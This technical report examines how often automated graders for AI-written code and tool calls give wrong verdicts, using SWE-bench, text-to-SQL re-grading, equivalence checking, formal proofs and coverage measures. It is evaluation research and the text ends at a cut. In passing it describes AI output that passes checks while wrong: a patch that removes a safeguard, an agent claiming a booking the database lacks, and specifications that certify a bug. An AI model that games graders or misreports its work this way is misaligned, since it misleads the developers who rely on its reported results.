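# Coverage and reliability of automated graders for AI-generated code and tool calls

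## What an automated grader does and the two ways it can be wrong

An automated grader is a program or model that gives a verdict, usually pass or fail, on submitted work. In this report, the work is code and tool calls written by AI models. A tool call is a model's structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as a function that issues a refund. Developers use automated graders because models produce more output than people could read. A single score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, can require hundreds or thousands of verdicts, and training requires many more. A grader can pass a wrong submission, which is a false positive, or fail a correct one, which is a false negative. Both errors affect published scores and the reward a model learns from during training.

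### One task from instruction to verdict

SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark of 2,294 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature, that the project's developers later resolved. The model receives the issue text and the project's code, and it submits a patch, a set of edits to that code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two kinds of tests used to grade the patch. Fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the developers' own change and pass after it, check whether the patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after that change, check whether the patch has broken anything else. The model never sees the tests, and its patch must pass all of them. The developers' change contained both a solution and some of the tests, and that solution serves as the reference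 solution, or gold patch.

One task, sympy-22714, is based on a bug report for SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library. Creating a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 crashes when automatic evaluation is off. The crash produces an error about imaginary coordinates, although neither coordinate is imaginary. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, traced the bug to the function that extracts the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation off, Python treats the function's result as true whatever the input. The gold patch therefore checks explicitly whether the imaginary part is zero. The coding tool CodeStory submitted a simpler patch that runs the check for imaginary coordinates only when evaluation is on.

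Both patches stop the reported crash and pass the benchmark's tests, so the benchmark grades CodeStory's submission as a pass. But CodeStory's patch also disables a safeguard. Wang and colleagues used a language model to write another test that creates a point with a truly imaginary coordinate while evaluation is off. The program raises the proper error with the gold patch but accepts the invalid point with CodeStory's, so the pass was a false positive. Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct.

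The distinction between plausible and correct patches dates to 2015 and comes from automated program repair, a field in which search algorithms edited a faulty program until its tests passed. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined 414 patches from the repair system GenProg and found that 110 were plausible and 5 were correct. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, published the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues had GenProg repair student programs against one set of tests and then ran a second, independent set. The median patch passed all of the first set and 75% of the second. Before that study, researchers seldom judged repair systems by actual correctness, according to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020).

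### Five kinds of grader

The SWE-bench grader is a *test suite*. It runs the submitted code on chosen inputs and compares the code's behavior with the expected behavior. The part of a test that specifies the expected behavior is called the *oracle*.

Tool calls need other methods. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* outlines a task in which a customer-support agent handles a refund, with three more kinds of grader. *Call matching* compares the agent's calls with a list of required ones, here verifying the customer's identity, processing a refund of no more than 100 and sending a confirmation. A *state check* inspects the database, files or other environment after the work, here to confirm that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. It can catch an agent that says it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. A *model judge* is a language model that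 grades against written criteria, such as whether the agent explained the resolution clearly.

The fifth kind is *proof*, in which a program checks a formal argument that the code meets a written specification on every allowed input. A proof covers many more inputs than a set of tests can, but the code can still fail to do what the user wanted if the specification doesn't fully and correctly state it.

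Designers often combine graders. Anthropic describes one rule that requires a submission to satisfy every grader and another that requires a weighted total of their scores to reach a threshold. Under the first rule, adding a grader can only turn passes into fails, so it may remove false positives but may also create false negatives.

### The two-by-two table

Counting a grader's errors requires a second, more reliable judgement of the same submissions, usually from experts who read the code and sometimes from a much stronger set of tests. Comparing the two judgements gives four possible outcomes for each submission. Suppose 600 of 1,000 submissions are correct, and a grader fails 10% of the correct ones and passes 15% of the wrong ones.

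| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct submissions | 540 (true positives) | 60 (false negatives) | 600 |
| Wrong submissions | 60 (false positives) | 340 (true negatives) | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from these cells.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | Share of correct submissions that the grader passes | 540 / 600 = 90% |
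| True negative rate (TNR) | Share of wrong submissions that the grader fails | 340 / 400 = 85% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of wrong submissions that the grader passes, or 1 − TNR | 60 / 400 = 15% |
| Precision | Share of passed submissions that are correct | 540 / 600 = 90% |
| Agreement with experts | Share of all submissions on which grader and experts give the same verdict | 880 / 1,000 = 88% |

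The grader passes 600 submissions, so the reported score is 60%. The true share of correct work is also 60%. The score is exactly right although 120 of the verdicts behind it are wrong, because 10% of 600 happens to equal 15% of 400. Writing *p* for the true share of correct submissions, the relation is

reported score = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR.

With these two error rates, the errors cancel only when *p* is 60%. Solving the same equation for *p* corrects a score for grader error. Even when the errors cancel, they still affect anyone who relies on individual verdicts. A developer who installs all the passed patches installs 60 faulty ones, and a model in training is rewarded for 60 wrong answers and denied a reward for 60 right ones.

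Precision depends on the model as well as the grader. In the example, precision and TPR are both 90% only because the number of passed submissions equals the number of correct ones. If the same grader checks 1,000 submissions from a weaker model, of which 300 are correct, it passes 270 correct submissions and 105 wrong ones. Precision drops to 72%, while TPR and TNR stay the same. TPR and TNR are steadier than precision, but they can also shift when the kind of error changes, since a grader that catches every crash may miss most subtle mistakes.

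Agreement is the easiest of these figures to misread. If 900 of 1,000 submissions are correct, a grader that passes every submission agrees with the experts 90% of the time but catches no incorrect work. Experts also sometimes cannot tell whether code is correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 passing patches whose behaviour differed from the gold patch, and could not determine whether 51 of them were correct. Anthropic advises writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and checking model judges closely against human graders.

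### An error rate needs its denominator

A grader's error rate depends on which total the errors are divided by. CodeStory's patches passed on 311 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI built from tasks developers had screened. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the project's developers changed along with their fix. When Wang and colleagues also ran all the projects' other tests, 26 of the 311 patches turned out to be wrong. Those 26 are 8.4% of the patches that passed, and they account for 5.2 percentage points of CodeStory's score, which counts all 500 tasks. If all 189 failed tasks deserved to fail, there were 215 wrong submissions and the grader passed 12% of them. That share would be higher if the grader passed other wrong patches that went undetected, or if it failed some correct ones.

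It is easy to confuse the share of passing patches that are wrong with the share of all patches that are wrong. Across three tools, Wang and colleagues found that on average 7.8% of *passing* patches were wrong, which lowered the scores by 4.5 points. The paper's abstract gives the 7.8% as a share of all patches.

Some studies can measure only one of the rates. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the main analysis sent project maintainers only the patches that the automated grader had passed, and counted every other patch as a failure. This design measures how many passing patches the maintainers would reject, but not how many acceptable patches the grader failed, because it assumes there were none. METR considers this assumption fairly reasonable, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives reason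 to doubt it. OpenAI's engineers found serious faults in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the tasks they audited, and many of the tests rejected correct solutions.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, and the benchmark's other 362 tasks were outside the audit. OpenAI chose the 138 because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, a criterion that tends to select faulty tasks. The 59.4% comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500 in the benchmark.

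The figure is also a share of tasks, not an error rate for verdicts. Two similar figures for SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark that also draws on the history of code projects, don't confirm each other because they measure these two different quantities. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the data company Datacurve found wrong verdicts on roughly a third of the trials it reviewed, where a trial is one attempt at one task. A task with lax tests still yields the right verdict on a correct submission, as does a task with unfair tests on a badly wrong one. A benchmark with 30% broken tasks could therefore produce few wrong verdicts or many, depending on what models submit.

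### Where the errors come from

Many wrong verdicts trace back to one of three faults in the grader. (Broken test environments, which fail every submission alike, are a separate problem.)

**Untested behaviour.** No test in the SWE-bench suite for sympy-22714 created an imaginary point with evaluation off, so the suite could not detect that the safeguard was gone. Qi and colleagues found the same problem in older repair systems. In several programs, a safety check fired when it should not have. The tests included a case where the check fired wrongly but none where it needed to fire, and the generated patches deleted the check. In libtiff, an image-file library, this reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code. Testing more inputs fixes this kind of fault.

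**Some tests run the relevant code but check too little of the result.** Of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, 73 checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which conventionally means it finished normally, so they could pass however wrong the output image was. GenProg accepted 155 libtiff patches on this basis, and 137 of them gave incorrect output on the tests' own inputs. Qi and colleagues call such a test a weak proxy. Adding more inputs with the same check would not have helped, because these tests did not compare the output with the correct image. Common measures of test coverage don't reveal the gap either, because they record which code ran.

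**A check can require something the task never asked for.** This fault makes correct work fail, whereas the first two let wrong work pass. In a sound task from OpenAI's screening of SWE-bench, the issue reports that SymPy's kernS function crashes on a particular expression, and the test checks that the function now handles that expression. In an unsound task, scikit-learn-14520, the issue reports that a machine-learning library ignores one of its own settings, but the test requires a deprecation warning, a notice that the setting is being phased out, in exact words. The issue mentions no warning, and the developers settled the wording in a discussion that the model cannot see, so a reasonable fix has almost no chance of passing.

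The screening concentrated on this third fault. OpenAI asked its annotators to rate whether the fail-to-pass tests rejected valid solutions. It did not ask them to rate whether the tests accepted invalid ones, and annotators could report that problem only as free text among other major problems. A task such as sympy-22714 could therefore end up in the "Verified" set with the gap in its tests unfixed. OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro does have a category for low-coverage tests, alongside overly strict tests, underspecified prompts and misleading prompts. It defines low-coverage tests as those that check too little of the requested feature. This covers both missing inputs and missing comparisons, although the two need different repairs.

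Occasionally a test contradicts the task, and then both kinds of error occur. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task from the flipt project in which an operator should return true when a value is absent from a list. The developers first implemented it by mistake as a copy of the opposite operator, and the benchmark took its tests from that version. The test requires the operator to return false for the value 3 and a list that does not contain 3, so it rejects a correct submission and accepts one that reproduces the old bug.

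## Why no grader can decide in general whether two programs behave alike

CodeStory's patch for sympy-22714 passed because no test used an input on which it differed from the gold patch. An ideal grader would instead read the submission and the reference solution and report whether they give the same result on every allowed input, which is called semantic equivalence. No such grader can exist for ordinary programming languages, because of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation.

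### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

Rice's theorem covers properties of what a program does, such as returning the square of its input, rather than properties of its text, such as containing a loop. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, the property is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine in finite time, for every program, whether the program has it. Behaving like the reference solution is such a property, so grading by equivalence is undecidable.

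Much of the trouble in this area comes from programs that never finish, so it is natural to hope that the problem disappears when every program is sure to stop. It doesn't, and the proof is short. It starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every machine M and input w, whether M eventually halts when it runs on w. Given M and w, write two programs that take a whole number x:

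```
P(x): run M on w for x steps; return 1 if M has halted, otherwise 0
Q(x): return 0
```

P always finishes, because it runs M for only x steps, and Q finishes at once. If M never halts on w, P returns 0 for every x, as Q does, so the two programs are equivalent. If M does halt, say after 5,000 steps, P returns 1 for every x of 5,000 or more, so they are not equivalent. P and Q are therefore equivalent exactly when M never halts on w.

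Suppose a grader could decide equivalence for every pair of programs that always finish. Anyone could then solve the halting problem for any M and w by writing out P and Q, which doesn't require running M, and giving both to the grader. Turing's result rules that out, so no such grader can exist.

### What this means for tests

Every test suite that a developer fixes in advance misses some incorrect P, however many inputs it contains. Suppose the task is to return 0 for every input, Q is the reference solution, and n is the largest input in the suite. For a machine that halts after exactly n + 1 steps, P returns 0 on every test and passes, but it is wrong on every input from n + 1 upward. Real submissions seldom look like P, but a counter that overflows or a buffer that fills up also fails only beyond some threshold.

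Reading the submission before choosing tests helps in many cases, but no method works in every case. If an algorithm could compute, for any two terminating programs, a finite list of inputs certain to expose any difference, running both programs on that list would decide whether they are equivalent, which no algorithm can do in general.

It is easier to show that two programs differ than to show that they are equivalent. When both programs always finish, a search through x = 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find a difference if there is one, and anyone can confirm it by running the programs on that input. If the programs are equivalent, the search never ends, and their agreement on every input tried so far doesn't guarantee that they will agree on the next.

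Mutation testing runs into this asymmetry. It measures a test suite by making small changes to a program and counting how many of the altered copies, called mutants, fail at least one test. A mutant that passes every test may contain a fault that the suite missed, or it may be equivalent to the original, meaning that it behaves exactly the same way. For example, a loop that counts up from 0 in steps of one stops at the same point whether its condition is "i < 10" or "i ≠ 10". No algorithm can decide for every mutant whether it is equivalent. The mutation score is the share of non-equivalent mutants that fail at least one test, so its denominator cannot always be computed.

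Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, leave equivalent mutants in the denominator of the mutation score on the ground that they are usually very few. This makes a test suite look slightly weaker than it is. If 80 of 100 mutants fail a test and 5 of the other 20 are equivalent to the original, the approximate score is 80%, while the true score is 80 out of 95, or 84%. Anyone who labels almost-correct solutions as wrong or equivalent faces the same difficulty in identifying equivalent programs.

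### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem implies that no single method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike. It does not rule out a proof for any particular pair. For example, simple algebra shows that a program computing 2xy and one computing (x + y)² − x² − y² agree on all whole numbers.

Equivalence is decidable for some whole classes of programs as well. A function of two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, and if every run finishes, a grader can try them all. Two 64-bit numbers have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations, so equivalence is still decidable, but a grader has a chance of finishing only if it reasons about many inputs at once. Code without loops or recursion has a finite number of paths, and if it works on fixed-width integers, a checker can turn each path into a formula and use the formulas to decide equivalence.

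Programs written in languages too limited to express every computation are often easier to verify, but not always. SQL, the standard language for database queries, is much more limited than Python, yet no algorithm can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they always return the same result, as Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Bound to be Complete*.

A grader may also answer "unknown", in which case its designer must choose which answers to guarantee. Ding and colleagues distinguish sound verifiers, whose proofs of equivalence are always right, from complete ones, whose findings of non-equivalence are always right. Suppose the reference solution is correct and only equivalent submissions deserve to pass. If a grader passes only submissions that a sound verifier has proved equivalent, it has no false positives but fails some correct work. If it instead fails only those that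 a complete verifier has found non-equivalent, it has no false negatives but passes some wrong work. No verifier for an undecidable language can be both sound and complete, so the kind of error a grader makes depends largely on whether it passes or fails submissions marked "unknown".

Most tool calls are easier to compare than programs. Their arguments are finite, so a grader can compare two calls field by field and always finish, once matching rules specify which differences count. Comparison becomes hard again when an argument contains code or a database query, because the same request can be written in endlessly many ways. Free text poses a different problem, since there is no exact definition of when two sentences mean the same thing. A grader can compare the effects of two sequences of calls from one known starting state by running both and inspecting the results. Deciding whether they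 have the same effect from *every* starting state is again the program equivalence problem.

### How equivalence checkers work

Practical checkers express whether two programs can ever differ as a formula and give it to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Suppose the reference solution returns 2x, while the submission returns x + x when x is below 1,000 and 0 otherwise. A checker that uses bounded symbolic execution would have the solver search for an input where the two outputs differ, such as x = 1,000.

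1. It replaces the input with a symbol, x, that stands for any integer.
2. It follows each path through both programs and records the condition for taking that path and the result in terms of x. The submission has one path for x < 1,000, with result x + x, and one for x ≥ 1,000, with result 0.
3. If there are loops, it copies the loop body a fixed number of times and ignores longer runs. That number is the bound.
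4. It asks the solver for an x that meets a path's condition and makes the two results differ. On the first path, 2x ≠ x + x has no solution. On the second, 2x ≠ 0 has the solution x = 1,000.
5. It reports any solution as a counterexample, which a user can confirm by running both programs. If there is none, the programs agree on every input within the bound. If the solver runs out of time, the answer is "unknown".

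A thousand tests on the inputs 0 to 999 would have passed this submission.

Compiler developers apply the method to optimizations, the rewrites that make code faster. In translation validation, a tool checks the result of each rewrite, so developers don't have to prove the whole compiler correct. *Alive2 Part 1* (Lopes and Regehr) describes such a tool for LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. Alive2 takes a function before and after optimization and either proves the new version acceptable or shows inputs on which it is not. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports 47 new bugs found by running the tool on LLVM's own test suite. Alive2 unrolls loops only up to a bound, so it can miss bugs, but its design avoids false alarms.

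Alive2 checks refinement, which is looser than equivalence. An optimized function has to match the original only where the original's behavior is defined. In C, for example, adding two signed integers whose sum is too large has no defined result, so the optimized function may do anything in that case. Refinement is often a fairer standard for grading. If a task excludes negative inputs, a submission that differs from the reference solution only on those inputs is not wrong, but a checker that ignored the exclusion would fail it.

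### Re-grading database queries

The clearest use of equivalence checking on AI output is in text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question into a database query. The usual grader runs the model's query and a human-written reference query on one stored database and passes the model's query if the results match. Two queries that are not equivalent can still return the same results on that database by coincidence.

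*VeriEQL* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) searches for a database on which two queries give different results. In one example, both queries recommend web pages that a user's friends like and the user does not, but they combine the tables of friends and pages differently. For a user without friends, one returns nothing and the other returns rows with an empty value. VeriEQL creates tables of at most two rows in which every cell is a symbol. It adds the database's rules, such as which columns must be unique, and translates each operation in the queries into a formula. A solver then searches for table contents that obey the rules and make the results differ, and in this example it finds some. Across 24,455 pairs of queries, VeriEQL proved or disproved equivalence within its bounds for 77%, compared with under 2% for the best earlier bounded checker.

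The formulas grow quickly with the bound. Ding and colleagues describe a pair of queries with 29 syntax elements in total, for which the standard encoding needs a formula of 2,916 elements when each table has one row and 18,001 when each has three. Their checker, SQLUTION, encodes each query more compactly, as a function that gives the number of times any row appears in the result. The solver then searches for a row on which the two functions differ. SQLUTION handled all 997 pairs in their evaluation, whereas the previous leading complete verifier supported 716.

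*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) used an extended version of VeriEQL to re-grade ten text-to-SQL systems on 1,533 questions from BIRD, a popular benchmark. For each query that BIRD's grader had passed, SpotIt searched for a database on which that query and BIRD's reference query, the gold query, gave different results. It started with one row per table and went up to five, and it ran both queries on any database it found to confirm the difference. Measured accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. A stricter version also ran each system's queries on the databases found for the other systems. Under it, the top-ranked system, CSC-32B, dropped from 71.3% to 57.8% and from first place to fourth, because 207 of its 1,094 passing queries (19%) were not equivalent to the gold query. Raising the limit from one row per table to two exposed many more differences, but going beyond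 three added little.

Only some of these differences were errors by the systems. When Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of CSC-32B's separated queries by hand, the system's query was wrong in 26% of cases and the question was ambiguous in 10%. In most cases the gold query was wrong. One question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The gold query was supposed to exclude two recorded values, but its condition makes the database ignore the second. Both queries happened to return the same birth date on BIRD's database. If the sample is representative, about 54 of the 207 differences were the system's own errors, which would lower its score by about 3.5 points, not 13.5. An equivalence checker measures agreement with the reference solution, so errors in that solution make its grades less reliable.

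SpotIt leaves a pass in place when the solver times out or cannot handle a query. This matters little on BIRD, where the tool could analyze about 94% to 97% of the passing queries. On Spider 2.0, a harder benchmark, it supported only about half of GPT-5's passing queries. Other systems also combine the checker with execution results. *VeriPIE* (2026), which selects among candidate queries, falls back on a ranking based on execution results when verification is inconclusive. The training method in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) calls VeriEQL only after the results match, and limits it to two rows per table and 30 seconds.

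### How well language models predict equivalence

A language model can also classify two programs as equivalent or not. The model is itself a program, so it cannot classify every pair correctly, but it might be right about most pairs that occur in practice.

*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 program pairs, half of them equivalent, in four languages. The pairs came from compilers, other program-rewriting tools and programming-contest submissions. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with 78.0% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. It was far better at spotting differences than at recognizing equivalence, especially when a tool had thoroughly restructured the code.

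Models score much higher in newer tests on short programs. For *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) made one to five simple edits, such as renaming a variable or swapping plus and minus, to introductory Python programs. Qwen3-235B judged 99.69% of the pairs correctly when prompted to reason step by step, and 88.02% with a plain prompt. The weakest model, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 55.49% because it judged nearly all the pairs to be different.

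If a grader passes any program that a model calls equivalent to a correct reference solution, the rates that matter are the model's accuracy on pairs that are equivalent and its accuracy on pairs that are not.

| Model and material | Equivalent pairs judged correctly (TPR) | Non-equivalent pairs judged correctly (TNR) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, graphics-processor code (Li and colleagues) | 27.5% | 90.5% |
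| o3-mini, assembly code (Li and colleagues) | 69.5% | 99.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, short Python programs (Saghatchian and colleagues) | 11.6% | 99.3% |

Used this way, o3-mini would fail nearly three-quarters of the correct submissions in the first row. The high scores on short Python programs may not carry over to real submissions, because correct solutions by different authors often share little structure. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) found that OpenAI's o4-mini had high accuracy on machine-made pairs but much lower accuracy on code that people had written independently.

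A correct verdict may also rest on poor reasoning. In SCRBench, Mistral-Small-24B judged 94.71% of pairs correctly, but when told that two programs differed, it identified the responsible edit only 54.44% of the time. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) asked five models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Opus-5.5, for arguments that software could check. One task compares two versions of a program that draws a fractal pixel by pixel. The original resets two variables at the end of each pixel, and the optimized version resets them at the start of the next. Opus-5.5 correctly called the programs equivalent, but it wrongly argued that the variables always match at the top of the main loop. They can differ there between pixels, and in one run the original holds 0 and 0 while the optimized version holds 5 and 0.

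Every model in that study gave the right verdict on at least 66% of the tasks. The benchmark contains only equivalent pairs, so this figure resembles a true positive rate, and a model that always answered "equivalent" would score 100%. The models differed more in their proofs, of which the checker accepted between 36% and 94% without feedback. When the models could revise failed steps, the overall rate rose from 56.4% to 80%, and the two strongest models exceeded 97%. Opus-5.5 produced a valid proof for the fractal program, with a separate case for the moment between pixels.

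### Proof as a grader

A checker can confirm a written proof step by step even though no algorithm can find a proof for every correct program. A grader that requires a proof therefore avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem by leaving whoever submits the code to find the proof. It rejects correct programs submitted without a proof it can check. Even a sound proof guarantees only that the program meets its formal specification, which may not cover everything the user wanted.

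Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, measured how much this limit matters. Their verifier, Astrogator, checks programs in Ansible, a language for configuring computers. Ansible's loops are generally simple, which makes automatic verification easier. The researchers wrote 21 tasks, such as copying a file or installing a package, and translated each into a formal query by hand. Astrogator simulates a program symbolically and checks that it performs every action in the query. Six language models wrote 1,260 programs, and the researchers judged nearly all by running them on virtual machines.

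| | Astrogator accepts | Astrogator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 277 | 57 | 334 |
| Wrong programs | 70 | 856 | 926 |

The true positive rate is 82.9% and the true negative rate is 92.4%. Of the 347 accepted programs, 79.8% were correct. This precision is low partly because only 26.5% of all programs were correct. For GPT-4, which got 51.4% right, the same rates would give a precision of about 92%.

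Most of the wrong acceptances happened because the queries were incomplete. Of the 70 wrongly accepted programs, 61 would have worked under extra assumptions that did not hold on the test machines, such as the existence of a particular user account. Another 7 did something extra that the query had not forbidden. For example, some programs restarted a computer every time, although the query asked for a restart only if necessary. One task, copying a file from one place to another on a remote machine, accounted for 49 of the 70. The programs copied the file from the controlling machine instead, which the verifier accepted on the assumption that the two source files had the same contents. Without that task, 93% of accepted programs were correct. Astrogator lists such assumptions for the user to review, but the evaluation counted the programs as accepted regardless.

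Astrogator rejected 57 correct programs, 39 of them for the more ordinary reason that it accepted only one form of an answer where several work. For instance, it required a web address to end in ".git", although the address also works without that ending.

### When the specification is weak or missing

Councilman and colleagues wrote their specifications themselves, but in many newer systems a language model writes the specification, the code and the proof. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examines what "verified" means in that setting, using Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer specifies what a function must achieve by writing a postcondition, a condition that the result must meet whenever the function returns. Without a postcondition, Dafny still checks other things, such as that the function terminates, but it has no stated result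 to prove.

One study rebuilt an earlier system for generating verified code and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, with ten attempts at each. The Dafny verifier accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1%. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a condition or function defined in a separate specification file.

The paper's headline result is the contrast between 99.1% and 1.9%. The 1.9% counts references to the separate file, so it isn't the share of programs with a meaningful specification. It leaves out meaningful postconditions written directly in the code, such as "the result equals 2x", and includes references to conditions that are always true. A more informative figure is that 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all. But that figure comes from one system, whose prompt includes a worked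 example that lists expected outputs instead of a postcondition. Dafny assumes those outputs are correct during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The figure therefore doesn't show how often models leave out postconditions when someone asks for them.

A program without a postcondition can still be correct. Of the 1,640 programs, 92.6% passed HumanEval's own tests and 77.4% passed a stricter set, so at least 355 of the 1,625 verified programs (22%) failed the stricter tests. Verification did not rule out those faults because nobody had stated what the functions should return.

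A postcondition can also be too weak. In one of the paper's examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result not be negative. A function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it, and Dafny accepts the proof. Vempaty and colleagues measured how often verified code still fails, using their own system, which rejects any component whose postcondition does not refer to the specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a plausible cause, though errors in the tests or in translating the code to Rust could explain some of the failures.

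A specification can be tested much as code can. One method turns the postcondition into a small program and checks that it accepts known correct outputs and rejects known wrong ones. When this check and three others were applied to 1,316 Rust programs that had already passed both verification and the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) passed all four. In grading, a weak specification is harmless when the program is correct, but it would also let a wrong program through.

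Letting a model see the code before it writes the specification is also risky. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a written requirement and an implementation that was sometimes wrong. When the code was wrong, the models sometimes wrote specifications that were too weak to reveal the mismatch with the requirement or that repeated the code's mistake. Proving the code correct against a specification that repeats its mistake would certify the bug as intended behavior.

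## How test coverage is measured and what it fails to guarantee

Test suites are the usual grader for code, but a suite can run only a small sample of the possible inputs. To judge whether the sample is good enough, developers usually measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during the tests. Coverage is easy to compute, but code can run, produce a wrong result and still pass, as happened in the libtiff tests.

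### Statement coverage, branch coverage and mutation score

Suppose a shop ships orders of 50 or more for free and charges 5 for smaller ones, and all order totals are whole numbers. A programmer gets the boundary slightly wrong:

```
fee = 5
if total > 50:
    fee = 0
return fee
```

An order of exactly 50 should ship free, but this program charges 5 for it.

The simplest measure is

statement coverage = statements that run during the tests ÷ all executable statements.

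A single test with a total of 80 runs all four statements, so it already gives 100%. A stricter measure counts the outcomes of each decision, such as true and false for an "if":

branch coverage = branches that the tests take ÷ all branches.

The test with a total of 80 runs only the true branch, so branch coverage is 50%. A second test with a total of 20 runs the other branch and raises coverage to 100%. Both tests pass because the program correctly charges no fee on a total of 80 and a fee of 5 on a total of 20. Only a test with a total of 50 exposes the fault, because the program charges the right fee for every other total.

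Multiple condition coverage is stricter still. It requires a test for every combination of the conditions inside a decision, or 2ⁿ tests for n conditions. The most critical aircraft software has to meet a related measure, modified condition/decision coverage. Neither would help here, because the decision has only one condition and the tests at 20 and 80 already satisfy both measures.

Mutation testing, introduced earlier, measures what the tests notice rather than what they run:

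mutation score = mutants that fail at least one test ÷ all non-equivalent mutants.

Five small changes to the shipping program give these results with the tests at 20 and 80:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| ">" becomes "<" | fails both tests |
| "50" becomes "0" | fails at 20 |
| "fee = 5" becomes "fee = 0" | fails at 20 |
| "fee = 0" disappears | fails at 80 |
| ">" becomes "≥" | passes both tests |

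The mutation score is 4 out of 5, or 80%. The surviving mutant is the correct program. It differs from the original only when the input is 50, so it shows a developer which input the tests are missing. *Long Term Effects of Mutation Testing* (Fraser, Ivanković and Just, 2021) describes this as mutation testing's advantage over coverage, since artificial defects reveal holes in a test suite and suggest specific tests to fill them.

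A surviving mutant suggests an input to test but not the correct output. A developer who works from the shop's rule will write a test that expects free shipping at 50, which fails on the original program and exposes the fault. If a tool instead copies the program's current output, its test will expect a fee of 5. The original program passes that test and the last mutant fails it, so the mutation score rises to 100% even though the suite now requires the wrong fee.

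When the original program is correct, the mutation score is the tests' true negative rate on artificial mistakes. Coverage can't be interpreted this way, and it can differ greatly from the mutation score. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 12 fairly small models write tests for a set of programming-puzzle solutions. On average, the tests covered 92% of statements and 82% of branches, but the mutation score was 50%.

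### Coverage of the stated requirements

All three measures start from the code. A grader is supposed to check what the task asked for, which suggests a fourth measure:

requirement coverage = requirements that at least one test checks ÷ all stated requirements.

The shipping rule contains three requirements if the boundary counts separately: orders below 50 pay for shipping, orders of exactly 50 ship free, and orders above 50 ship free. The tests at 20 and 80 check two of the three. If "50 or more" counts as a single requirement, the same tests check two out of two, so the percentage depends on how finely a person or a model divides the task. Code coverage doesn't have this problem because a tool can count statements and branches automatically.

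But requirement coverage can reveal missing code. If the shop also said that furniture never ships free and the programmer forgot that rule, statement and branch coverage would stay at 100%, because there would be no furniture code to leave untested.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, show how a test suite can score well on mutants and still leave a stated requirement unchecked. A coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, each from a specification with ten requirements, and wrote its own tests. The researchers ran these tests on 46 mutants, which were versions of the services with one deliberate fault each. They also ran tests written by a second copy of the model that had seen the specification but not the code. In another condition, the second copy then read the code and added more tests.

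| Who wrote the tests | Mutation score | Deliberate faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that wrote the code | 95.2% | 85.1% |
| A fresh copy, from the specification alone | 96.3% | 90.6% |
| A fresh copy, from the specification and then the code | 99.3% | 95.4% |

The first two suites differ by about one point in mutation score but by more than five points in faults caught. In one service, the specification said that the label used to recognize a repeated payment request belongs to the user, not to the login session. The agent implemented this correctly in every run but never tested it, so its tests passed a version that broke the rule. The study is small, though, and on one of the three services, all three suites caught the same 14 of 15 faults.

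### Triggering a fault and detecting it

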